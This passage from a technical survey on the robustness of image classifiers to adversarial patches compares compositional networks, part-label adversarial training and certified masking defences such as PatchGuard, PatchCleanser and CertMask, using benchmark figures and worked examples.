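Results on traffic signs suggest that this mismatch matters. Rao and colleagues' network had an error rate of 10.4% when patches covered 6% of the image, while the baseline in the CompNet study misclassified about 80% of the images it had otherwise classified correctly when patches covered only 1%. The networks and image sizes also differ, so the training attack is only one possible cause of the gap. On face recognition, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) also found that adversarial training barely changed the success of an attack that searches over patch positions. Researchers have since proposed other ways to generate training patches, such as *IPG* (2025) for object detectors, but nobody appears to have compared the resulting networks with a CompNet.

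### The cost on traffic signs

The CompNet performed poorly on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, where many classes differ only in a detail such as the number on a speed limit sign. It correctly classified 61.7% of untouched signs, against about 95% for both versions of VGG16. Yuille, one of the study's authors, attributes this in the slides *Robust Object Detection Under Occlusion with Compositional Generative Networks* to the CompNet's use of only high-level features, which don't capture fine detail.

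An attack success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it makes a model with many initial errors look more robust than it is. The accuracy that remains under attack is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For the CompNet under Texture PatchAttack, that is 61.7% × (1 − 0.237), or about 47%. The next table gives both figures for single patches covering 1% of the image.

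| Traffic signs (%) | Accuracy, no attack | Texture PatchAttack: success | Accuracy left | Sparse-RS: success | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 9 | 92.6 | 7 |
| VGG16 with adversarial training | 95.5 | 79.9 | 19 | 79.4 | 20 |
| CompNet | 61.7 | 23.7 | 47 | 43.9 | 35 |
| CompNet with part-based fine-tuning | 75.9 | 40.6 | 45 | 64.2 | 27 |
| The same, combined with VGG16, threshold 0.99 | 85.1 | 36.4 | 54 | 66.0 | 29 |
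| The same, combined with VGG16, threshold 0.95 | 93.0 | 64.4 | 33 | 75.8 | 23 |

Part-based fine-tuning is Cosgrove and colleagues' remedy for the missing detail. Before building the CompNet, they retrain the backbone so that single positions in the feature map can identify the class. A linear classifier with weights $W$ turns the feature list $f_i$ at each position into class probabilities, and the training uses the highest probability that any position gives to the class:

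$$p(y\mid F)=\max_i\;\mathrm{softmax}(Wf_i)_y.$$

If three positions on a "70" sign give that class probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the result is 0.9, the highest of the three. The red border can stay ambiguous as long as the digits are distinctive. When the researchers then cluster the features into part types, they find separate types for the "30" and the "70", whereas the original CompNet had generic types shared by all speed limits.

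The fine-tuned model gains 14 points of ordinary accuracy but does slightly worse than the original under Texture PatchAttack and 8 points worse under Sparse-RS. Cosgrove and colleagues report this trade-off without testing its cause. The maximum is a plausible cause because it rewards features that identify a class from one small region. An attacker can then remove most of the evidence by covering that region, or supply false evidence by imitating another class's distinctive part. The CompNet still adds up its scores over all positions at test time, but those scores now come from features trained to identify a class on their own.

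The combined models use the CompNet as a backup for images on which the VGG16's confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, this restores ordinary accuracy to 93.0%, but an image never reaches the CompNet if a patch makes the VGG16 confidently wrong. More images reach the CompNet with the higher threshold and an adjustment that makes the VGG16 less confident, and that version has the highest accuracy of all under Texture PatchAttack, at 54%.

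For someone who needs about 93% ordinary accuracy, CompNets' advantage over adversarial training is 14 points under one attack and 3 under the other, Sparse-RS. The 3-point gap is about 28 of the 1,000 test signs. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) says CompNets perform similarly to adversarially trained models. That fits the Sparse-RS result for the 93% model, but not the vehicle results.

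### Can the occluder switch explain the robustness?

Cosgrove and colleagues attribute the CompNet's robustness to its ability to find a patch and ignore it. Maps of its occlusion scores do locate most patches, with some false alarms in the background. In one example, the attack pasted wheels onto a vehicle and the CompNet treated them as occluders.

At each position, the switch gives a class the larger of its object score $E$ and the occluder score $O$. Compare the true class $y$ with a rival $r$ at a position under the patch, using one template for each:

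$$\max(E_y,O)-\max(E_r,O)\;\ge\;-\max(E_r-O,\,0).$$

At this position, each class gets the larger of two scores, one for how well the class explains the patch and one for how well the occluder model does. Even if the patch fits the true class badly, that class can fall behind a rival only if the rival explains the patch better than the occluder model does. The switch between the two scores therefore limits how far the patch can lower the true class's score relative to the others, but it doesn't stop a patch from raising a rival's score.

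In this invented example, a car spans four positions and a patch covers the last two. The occluder score is −5 everywhere.

| Patch | Car's scores | Total | Bus's scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A texture unlike either vehicle | −2, −2, −5, −5 | −14 | −4, −4, −5, −5 | −18 |
| Bus parts where the bus template expects them | −2, −2, −5, −5 | −14 | −4, −4, −2, −2 | −12 |

The switch protects the car's score equally well in both rows, yet the bus wins in the second.

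The learned weights limit how much a patch can help a rival class. The object and occluder models mix the same part types, so the ratio of their likelihoods can't exceed the largest ratio between their weights. Suppose that at some position the largest ratio is for a wheel, which has a weight of 0.5 in the bus template and 0.005 in the occluder model. A patch there can put the bus ahead of the occluder by at most $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ in log-likelihood, apart from a constant for the prior probability of occlusion. The limit is very loose for parts whose weight in the occluder model is close to zero.

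The attacker also has to put the right part in the right place, because the templates specify a layout. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, give some evidence that this is hard on vehicles. With one patch, Sparse-RS succeeded 5.8% of the time against the CompNet, 33.5% against the adversarially trained network and 84.7% against the plain one. With four patches, Texture PatchAttack succeeded against these networks 8.2%, 53.3% and 88.0% of the time, respectively.

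The CompNet fails differently on some traffic signs. In several of the cases that Cosgrove and colleagues illustrate, it detects the patch but still confuses the sign with a similar one, because the patch hides the part that distinguishes them. If a patch covers the first digit of a "30", the sign could equally be a "70", and no method of ignoring occluders can recover the hidden digit.

Cosgrove and colleagues didn't attack a CompNet without the switch, so the templates may account for some of the CompNet's advantage. The CompNet also uses features from an earlier layer than VGG16's final classifier does, which limits how far a patch's effect can spread across the feature map.

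### An attacker who knows about the switch

Low success rates can also result from a poor search. When the CompNet treats a patch as an occluder for every class, changing the patch's texture changes all the class scores by the same amount. The differences between scores stay the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help, and a black-box search could miss a damaging patch even if one exists. An attacker with white-box access could see from a rival class's templates which parts belong where, and could also use gradients, since the CompNet's classification layers are differentiable.

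Cosgrove and colleagues tested only black-box attacks, reasoning that these work against any architecture and are more likely in practice. Nobody appears to have published a white-box attack adapted to the occluder switch, or an independent replication of the patch experiments. *Compositional Generative Networks and Robustness to Perceptible Image Changes* (2021) reports patch attacks on the same two data sets, but it is not independent, because Cosgrove and the same three colleagues also worked on it. Kassaw and colleagues tested a CompNet independently, but not against attacks.

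Earlier tests of two digit classifiers give reason for caution. Like a CompNet, these classifiers model what each class looks like. Because gradients took too much computation, their designers used a black-box attack that changes up to 12 pixels, and measured error rates of 31% and 23%. Croce and colleagues attacked the same models with a version of Sparse-RS and raised the rates to 55% and 51%.

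Other defences that detect a patch and then neutralise it have had mixed results since. *IAP* (2025) introduced a less conspicuous patch that got past all six such defences in its tests. It succeeded every time against one of them, SAC, while no earlier attack in the comparison succeeded more than 11.6% of the time. For object detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that attacks adapted to the defence easily bypassed SAC, but that another defence, PAD, resisted them fairly well. A CompNet might fare differently, since it ignores patches through its class templates rather than a separate detector. Still, these results make its black-box figures a poor guide to its accuracy against an informed attacker. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) notes that the guarantee of a certified defence such as PatchCleanser does cover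 adaptive white-box attacks.

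## Part labels added to adversarial training

The patch experiments compared CompNets with adversarial training, but a network can also learn about parts while it trains on attacked images. Unlike CompNets, which find their part types without labels, the networks described here learn from training images in which people have outlined heads, legs or wings.

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) proposed part labels as an alternative to adding more training data, which was bringing smaller and smaller gains. In their slides, adversarial training with one million generated images gave 64.25% accuracy under attack, and fifty million gave 70.69%.

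### A segmenter followed by a small classifier

Their model has two stages. A segmentation network scores every pixel for each type of part and for the background, then a very small classifier receives only these scores, not the image. Each part type is specific to one class, so a bird's head and a reptile's head are different types.

The "downsampled" version converts the scores at each pixel into probabilities and average-pools each part's map to a 4×4 grid. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell averages 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. The grid records roughly where a part is and how much area it covers, but loses its exact outline. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, one position can change its cell's average by at most 1/3,136, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating it.

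The "bounding-box" version reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its vertical and horizontal spread. If $p(h)$ is the share of the part's total probability that lies in row $h$, the vertical centre and spread are

$$c=\sum_h h\,p(h),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\sum_h p(h)\,(h-c)^2}.$$

If a part has a quarter of its probability in row 2, half in row 3 and a quarter in row 4, its centre is row 3 and its spread is about 0.7 rows. If the part moves down ten rows, the centre becomes row 13 and the spread stays the same. Computing the centre and spread is a form of global pooling that keeps the part's position as a number.

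Both stages train together. PGD finds an attacked image $x^*$ that raises the classification loss, and training then minimises

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{class}}(x^*,y)+w\,L_{\text{parts}}(x^*,M),$$

where $M$ holds the part labels and $w$ sets how much they count.

### The gain over ordinary adversarial training

The main test uses Part-ImageNet, an existing set of about 24,000 photographs with part labels, sorted into 11 broad classes such as "quadruped" and "reptile". The attack is AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, with perturbations limited to 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

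| Part-ImageNet (%) | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Downsampled, PGD training | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Bounding-box, PGD training | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| Downsampled, TRADES | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| Bounding-box, TRADES | 90.8 | 24.1 |

With PGD training, the part models gain 11 to 12 points of ordinary accuracy but less than two points under attack. This is partly because the team tried several values of $w$ and reported a model about as robust as the baseline. In the TRADES rows, the models have matching ordinary accuracy instead, and the part models gain 12 to 16 points under attack. This gain is smaller at more robust settings. For example, at 83.4% ordinary accuracy, the downsampled model scores 38.0% under attack and ResNet-50 scores 31.2%.

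On street scenes, where the task was to tell people from vehicles, adding part labels to PGD training raised the downsampled model's ordinary accuracy from 79.5% to 94.8% and its accuracy under attack from 68.4% to 70.2%. On a third, much smaller data set with five classes, ordinary accuracy rose by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack by 0.7 points.

### Labels, outlines and pooling

Further tests on Part-ImageNet show where the gain comes from. All but the first row use the downsampled model.

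| PGD training (%) | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Two stages, no part labels | 76.9 | 39.6 |
| Two stages, outlines of whole objects | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Two stages, part labels | 85.6 | 39.4 |

The two-stage architecture, which includes the pooling, accounts for the whole gain in accuracy under attack. The labels add about nine points of accuracy on unattacked images. Three quarters of that comes from learning where the object is, and only the remaining two points come from dividing the object into parts.

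The amount of pooling had little effect on accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues varied the pooling grid from 1×1 (global average pooling) to 128×128, ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 84.3%, and accuracy under attack between 38.7% and 40.0%. The small classifier therefore seems to make little use of where the parts are, unlike a deformable part model, which depends on their arrangement.

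A likely reason is that the part types already identify the class. Once the segmenter has labeled a region as a reptile's head, the classifier needs little more information. Successful attacks fit this explanation, since they typically left the outlines of the parts intact but made the segmenter assign those parts to the wrong class.

Another segmentation network can produce most of the part labels. With 2,000 images labelled by hand and 18,000 labelled by that network, the model reached 84.9% accuracy without an attack and 39.8% under attack, about the same as with all 20,000 labelled by hand.

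### Rules about which parts touch

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, gave the arrangement of parts a larger role. Their system, ROCK, checks the segmented parts against rules that people wrote, such as that a bird's head touches its torso. It classifies an image as follows:

1. A segmentation network predicts parts on a 28×28 grid.
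2. For each class, the program keeps the largest connected region of each part and discards stray pieces.
3. It checks which of the class's rules hold, meaning that the two regions touch.
4. For each rule that holds, it adds up the network's confidence over both regions.

The score of class $c$ is a weighted average over its rules $r$:

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}.$$

$P_r$ is the summed confidence, $m_r$ is 1 if the regions touch and 0 otherwise, and $N_r$ is the number of training images in which the two parts touch. Suppose the head touches the torso in 80 training images and a wing touches the torso in 20, and the summed confidences are 50 and 40. If both pairs of regions touch, the bird's score is (80 × 50 + 20 × 40)/100 = 48. If a narrow gap opens between head and torso, the score drops to 8.

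Moving the whole bird doesn't change this score, as long as the segmentation moves with it. The only spatial information in the score is the size of the parts and which of them touch.

The next table shows what each ingredient adds on Pascal-Part-C, a set of about 8,600 images in ten classes. None of these networks had adversarial training, and the attacks are 40-step versions of PGD.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 |
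|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, same backbone | 80.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Segmenter, whole objects | 82.2 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Segmenter, parts, confidence summed | 84.8 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| The same with rules | 81.1 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| ROCK (rules weighted by frequency) | 80.7 | 28.2 | 8.6 |

ROCK is clearly more robust than the ordinary classifier at these limits, but they are far below the usual 8/255, where adversarial training is still necessary. On 125 ImageNet classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255, ROCK with plain PGD training kept 11.8% accuracy, against 10.4% for the ordinary classifier with the same backbone. With the most elaborate of four training methods, ROCK kept 17.3% and the ordinary classifier 9.7%.

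### When a gradient attack can't see a step

The touching test makes ROCK's robustness hard to measure. The value of $m_r$ is either 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on it but occasionally flips it. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so it doesn't steer PGD towards separating the head from the torso, even though that would help the attack. A defence with such a step can look robust merely because the attack has no useful gradient to follow.

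Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped design ROCK, raise this objection to it in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. They warn that the step may have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

ROCK's designers had anticipated the problem and built five attacks. Four target the segmentation, for example by pushing every position towards a random part or the background. The fifth ignores the touching test and follows the gradient of the rest of the score. The choice of attack made a large difference for adversarially trained networks. On Pascal-Part-C at 8/255, ROCK with PGD training kept at least 40.1% accuracy under each of the four segmentation attacks but only 29.0% under the fifth. AutoAttack, using gradients from the strongest of the five, lowered accuracy to 26.8%.

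Li and colleagues also tried three black-box attacks, which don't need ROCK's gradients. At 2/255, one that uses only the predicted class left the normally trained ROCK with 46.1% accuracy, while the best gradient attack left it with 8.6%. If ROCK were blocking gradients, the black-box attack would tend to lower accuracy more than the gradient attack. But the same black-box attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 32.1% accuracy, while PGD left it with 0%, so the black-box attack may be too weak to reveal blocked gradients.

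The doubt mainly concerns the rules, which add about eight points at 1/255 in the table above. The test that blocks the gradient is introduced in the same row, while the 14 points gained above that row come from networks without such a test. None of the five attacks replaces the test with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, which would make the evaluation stronger because PGD could then find perturbations that move parts away from each other.

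Sitawarin and colleagues' two-stage models avoid the problem because every step is differentiable. The team still checked for blocked gradients. Raising the perturbation limit to 32/255 cut the downsampled model's accuracy on Part-ImageNet to 1.1%, as expected if the attack works, and attacks that first misled the segmenter did no better than AutoAttack.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Both teams used small data sets because few images had part labels. The 2024 conference version of *PartImageNet++ Dataset* introduced part labels for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet. An extended version followed in January 2026. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining more than 400,000 parts, of about 3,300 types, in 100 images per class. A segmentation network trained on these images then labelled the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, using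 each image's known class to rule out parts that class doesn't have.

Li and colleagues dropped the two-stage design for two reasons. With 3,300 part types, the second stage needs many extra weights, and the full model has 60.9 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for a ResNet-50. The design also applies the part labels only to the network's last and coarsest feature map, so much of their detail is unused.

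The multi-scale part-supervised model (MPM) is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that are removed after training. These layers predict the parts from three feature maps, with 7×7, 14×14 and 28×28 positions. Connections from the coarser maps to the finer ones help because the finer maps contain less information about what an object is. The training loss adds the errors in the part predictions to the classification loss.

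The team compared MPM with a ResNet-50 that had the same adversarial training but no part labels. They tested both models with AutoAttack on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

| ImageNet (%) | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier ResNet-50 at 4/255 | 67.8 | 36.6 | 10.8 |
| New baseline, no part labels | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| Part labels, coarsest map only | 67.3 | 36.9 | 8.8 |
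| Part labels, three maps, unconnected | 67.4 | 36.9 | 11.7 |
| Two-stage model | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |

The comparison between MPM and its baseline best separates the effect of part labels from that of pooling, because the two are the same network once the extra layers are removed. The labels add one point at the standard limit of 4/255. The improved training recipe added more, since it put the baseline 1.5 points ahead of the best earlier ResNet-50.

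A one-point difference on 10,000 images is close to what chance could produce, but MPM also beat the baseline in the three other attack settings. The largest gain, from 21.6% to 24.3%, was against an attack that limits the length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, MPM with a different backbone gained 0.9 points at both 4/255 and 8/255.

However, two of the variants in the table use part labels and do worse under attack than the baseline without them. Training MPM with only the hand-made labels lowered its accuracy at 4/255 to 33.0%, perhaps because it overfitted to the labelled images. Training with outlines of whole objects, which had brought most of the benefit on Part-ImageNet, gave 37.3%, also below the baseline. MPM's advantage over the two-stage model is only 0.4 points, so the main argument for MPM is its smaller size.

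MPM also scored higher than the published figures for the two earlier designs on the classes those designs used. On the 11 broad classes, it kept 43.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.4% for the downsampled model. The team cautions that the models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weak evidence about the designs themselves.

### Adversarial training alone in 2026

One point is small next to what larger networks have gained from adversarial training alone. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong models, tested with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

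| Adversarially trained model | Parameters (millions) | No attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Swin-L is 20 points ahead of ResNet-101 under attack and 23 ahead of MPM, though MPM was tested on different photographs. ResNet-101 is smaller than Swin-L, but it also had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey average 46.7%, which is higher than even the best ResNet-50 with part labels. The MPM classification experiments used only small backbones, so it is unknown whether part labels would still add a point to a network like Swin-L.

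Part models are also supposed to make networks recognize objects more as people do. Li and colleagues measured how much a network's mistakes overlap with people's, beyond what chance would produce. Adversarial training raised this score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it only to 0.261.

Reznik and colleagues tested four robust models, none of them trained with part labels. They generated images on which two of the models confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance level, on images designed to set it against another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

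### Occluders and patches

None of the three projects tested occluders or adversarial patches. The closest they came was artificial snow, one of 15 kinds of image damage in a standard test. With ordinary training on Part-ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues' two part models were 80.1% and 80.7% accurate on snowy images, compared with 75.1% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with adversarial training, part labels raised accuracy on snowy images from 34.2% to 36.4%.

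The closest test to a patch attack is one that limits the sum of all changes to the pixel values. Li and colleagues set the limit at 75, which is enough to turn 25 black pixels white anywhere in the image. Under this attack, MPM kept 6.2% accuracy and its baseline kept 5.0%. Both models were trained only on small changes spread over the whole image, and adding part labels helped little against this different kind of attack.

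## Guaranteed defences against patches by masking and bounded pooling

The patch results for CompNets and adversarially trained networks hold only for the attacks tested. A certified defence proves, for each image it certifies, that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever the patch's content or position. Designers have obtained such proofs either by limiting how far a patch can move a pooled result or by covering the patch with a mask.

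### Why an average offers no protection

A ResNet-50 averages its features over a final 7×7 grid and then computes the class scores. Because that last step is linear, scoring every class at each of the 49 positions and then averaging the scores would give the same result. An attacker can therefore shift the average by any amount by making the score at one position extreme enough.

If the network clips every local score to between 0 and 1 before averaging, a patch that reaches four positions can move a class's average by at most 4/49, or about 0.08. The true class may lose that much while a rival gains as much, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 8/49.

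This bound is useful only if a patch affects few positions, but in an ordinary network it can affect nearly all of them. Each position in ResNet-50's final grid depends on a square 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, although the pixels near the square's centre matter most. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) fooled this network on 99.9% of ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNette, a subset of ten ImageNet classes, the patches raised the share of positions that favoured a wrong class from 15% to 56%, but the network misclassified 99% of the images. This was because the patches produced extremely high scores for the wrong class, which dominated the average.

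### Counting the positions a patch can reach

PatchGuard starts from a network that sees only small regions. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 ones, so each final position depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Let $p$ be the width of the patch, $r$ the width of these squares and $s$ the distance between neighbouring squares. Along each axis, the patch can affect at most

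$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

positions, where the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is that a square overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of $p+r-1$ places, and the network has one square starting every $s$ pixels. For a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of a 224-pixel image) and a BagNet with $r=17$ and $s=8$, this gives 48/8 = 6. The patch reaches at most 36 of the 676 positions, about 5%. For ResNet-50, with $r=483$ and $s=32$, the formula gives 17, but the grid is only 7 positions wide, so all 49 are exposed.

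In place of plain averaging, PatchGuard uses a step called robust masking:

1. Take the map of local scores for one class and set the negative ones to zero.
2. Find the $w\times w$ window with the highest total.
3. Remove that window and add up the remaining scores.
4. Do this for every class and return the class with the highest remaining total.

The certificate follows from what an attacker can gain. Suppose the patch reaches window $W$ and gives a rival class a total of $e$ there. The defence removes the window with the highest total, which must hold at least $e$, so the rival ends up with no more than it already had outside $W$. The worst outcome for the true class $y$ is that the patch wipes out its scores inside $W$ and the defence then removes its best remaining window $V$. Writing $u_c(i)$ for the score of class $c$ at position $i$ in the clean image, the answer is safe if

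$$\sum_{i\notin W}u_y(i)\;-\;\max_V\sum_{i\in V\setminus W}u_y(i)\;>\;\sum_{i\notin W}u_c(i)$$

for every window $W$ and every rival $c$.

In an invented example, an image has eight positions in a row, each scoring 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and the window is two positions wide. The patch can wipe out two of the dog scores and the defence removes two more, which leaves a dog total of 4 × 3 = 12. The cat total is at most 6 × 1 = 6, even if the patch raises a cat score to 1,000, because the defence removes the window that contains that score.

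Two earlier defences use the same idea without masking. Clipped BagNet limits each local score to the range from −1 to 1. Derandomised smoothing has a network classify many narrow strips of the image and takes a majority vote. In both, $k$ corrupted positions can close a lead of at most $2k$, so the defence certifies an image whose lead exceeds $2k$.

Counting in this way doesn't account for a patch affecting only neighbouring positions. Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven votes in a row, of which the third, sixth and ninth are wrong, and a patch that reaches three neighbouring votes. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 2 × 3, so the counting rule can't certify the image. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the patch can flip only two correct votes. The right class still wins by 6 to 5, and robust masking certifies the image.

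The restricted view lowers accuracy considerably. On ImageNet, the BagNet scores 56.5% without any defence, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Robust masking lowers the BagNet's accuracy slightly further, to 54.6%, and certifies 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. For the same patch size, clipped BagNet certifies 7.1% and derandomised smoothing 14.0%. On the ten classes of ImageNette, PatchGuard certifies 86.7%.

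### Covering the patch with a mask

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks parts of the image itself, so it works with any classifier and needs no special network. It uses a fixed set of square masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. A patch that extends past the end of one mask then starts late enough for the next mask to cover it. With the default 6×6 grid, the masks for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart.

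The defence classifies an image in up to two rounds:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own. If all 36 predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second one. If the prediction never changes, return it.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier gives the right answer on the clean version under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely, and the prediction under that mask must be right, so the 36 predictions can't all agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority prediction fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the image then shows only clean pixels and two masks. If the majority is wrong, the mask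 that covers the patch gives the right class as a minority prediction, no second mask changes it, and the defence returns it before reaching step 3.

| ImageNet, patch on 2% of the image (%) | No attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |

The transformer is 84.8% accurate without the defence, so the defence lowers accuracy by less than one point. The main drawback is speed, as the transformer took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, against 44 for PatchGuard. Using far fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but also cut certified accuracy to 44.3%, because each mask then had to be larger. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for a single label.

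### The certificate as an occlusion test

Certifying an image with 36 masks takes 666 predictions, one for each single mask and one for each of the 630 pairs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under all 666 occlusions. It measures worst-case invariance to occlusion, and the guarantee against patches can't be better than that invariance.

Average invariance is a poor guide to worst-case invariance. In the PatchGuard experiments, Xiang and colleagues masked a 6×6 window at every possible place in a BagNet's feature map. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 84.7%, but 27.0% of images were misclassified for at least one window position, compared with 14.6% without masking. Training can improve the worst case. Masking out the strongest region for the true class during training raised the BagNet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3%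 to 26.0%.

Traffic signs are a much harder test, because a single mask can hide the digits or symbol that distinguish them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to the German traffic sign benchmark with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. In a small convolutional network with normal training, a mask near the border raised the error rate to about 3%, but each of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

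Their remedy, mask-aware training, covers every training image with a random pair of the defence's own masks. Half the time, one of the two masks comes from the central part of the grid. The masks, the decision rule and the proof stay the same.

| Traffic signs, accuracy (%) | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
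| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| Small network, normal training | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |

With normal training, the defence makes both networks slightly less accurate under attack, because they misread the masked signs. With mask-aware training, the defence makes them more accurate under attack, and ResNet-50's certified accuracy rises from 4.8% to 60.0%. The test attack was fairly weak because the patch was optimised against the undefended network at one random location. A patch designed to beat the defence could do more damage, but after mask-aware training, no patch of that size or smaller can push the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on these test images below 60.0%.

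However, the gain is exaggerated because the normally trained networks used as the baseline had no CutOut training. PatchCleanser's default recipe already includes CutOut, with two large squares per training image. On ordinary photographs, where the comparison starts from CutOut, better masking during training has brought a much smaller gain. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposed a more targeted form of CutOut, and a version of it certifies 64.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.1% for the default. A test of plain CutOut on traffic signs would show how much the defence's own masks add.

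It is also unclear how far mask-aware training solved the original problem, because Saxena and colleagues give no separate figure for speed limits after the training. The 60.0% amounts to 1,200 of the 2,000 test signs. Since 1,349 of the test signs were not speed limits, those 1,200 could in principle include no speed limits at all. A network can learn to use the parts of digits that remain visible around a mask, but not digits that the masks hide completely.

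An architecture that tolerates occlusion might also help. Xiang and colleagues call invariance to masking crucial and name CompNets as a candidate, but they tested PatchCleanser only with a ResNet, a transformer and a network of dense layers.

### CertMask: a single round

PatchCleanser's second round is slow and demands correct answers under two masks at once. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, propose using just one round, with the masks arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and some class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority. With $k=6$ they report much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser:

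| Certified accuracy with a vision transformer (%) | PatchCleanser | CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% patch | 62.1 | 75.5 |
| ImageNette, 2% patch | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | 89.1 | 96.4 |

The four theorems establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed for full coverage, but none proves that the voting rule returns the right class. Suppose there are 20 masks, six of which cover the patch and give the correct answer, "dog". At least part of the patch stays visible under the other 14, so a proof has to allow for an attacker who controls those predictions. If six of them become "cat" and eight remain "dog", the rule returns "cat" because it appears exactly six times, even though "dog" has 14 votes. Such precise control may be difficult in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out.

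CertMask's 75.5% on ImageNet is also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an older defence that masks once and is guaranteed only to detect an attack, not to recover the right class. Without a proof of CertMask's voting rule, its figure can't count as the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

CertMask's saving in computation is also doubtful. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks $n$, while PatchCleanser's can grow with $n^2$, but CertMask uses far more masks. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch with their 48-pixel masks and $k=6$. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 predictions for an image without a patch and never more than 666 different ones. CertMask's masks are also smaller than PatchCleanser's 64-pixel ones and hide less of the object, which could explain part of its lead.

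### MRCert: certifying an image that may already carry a patch

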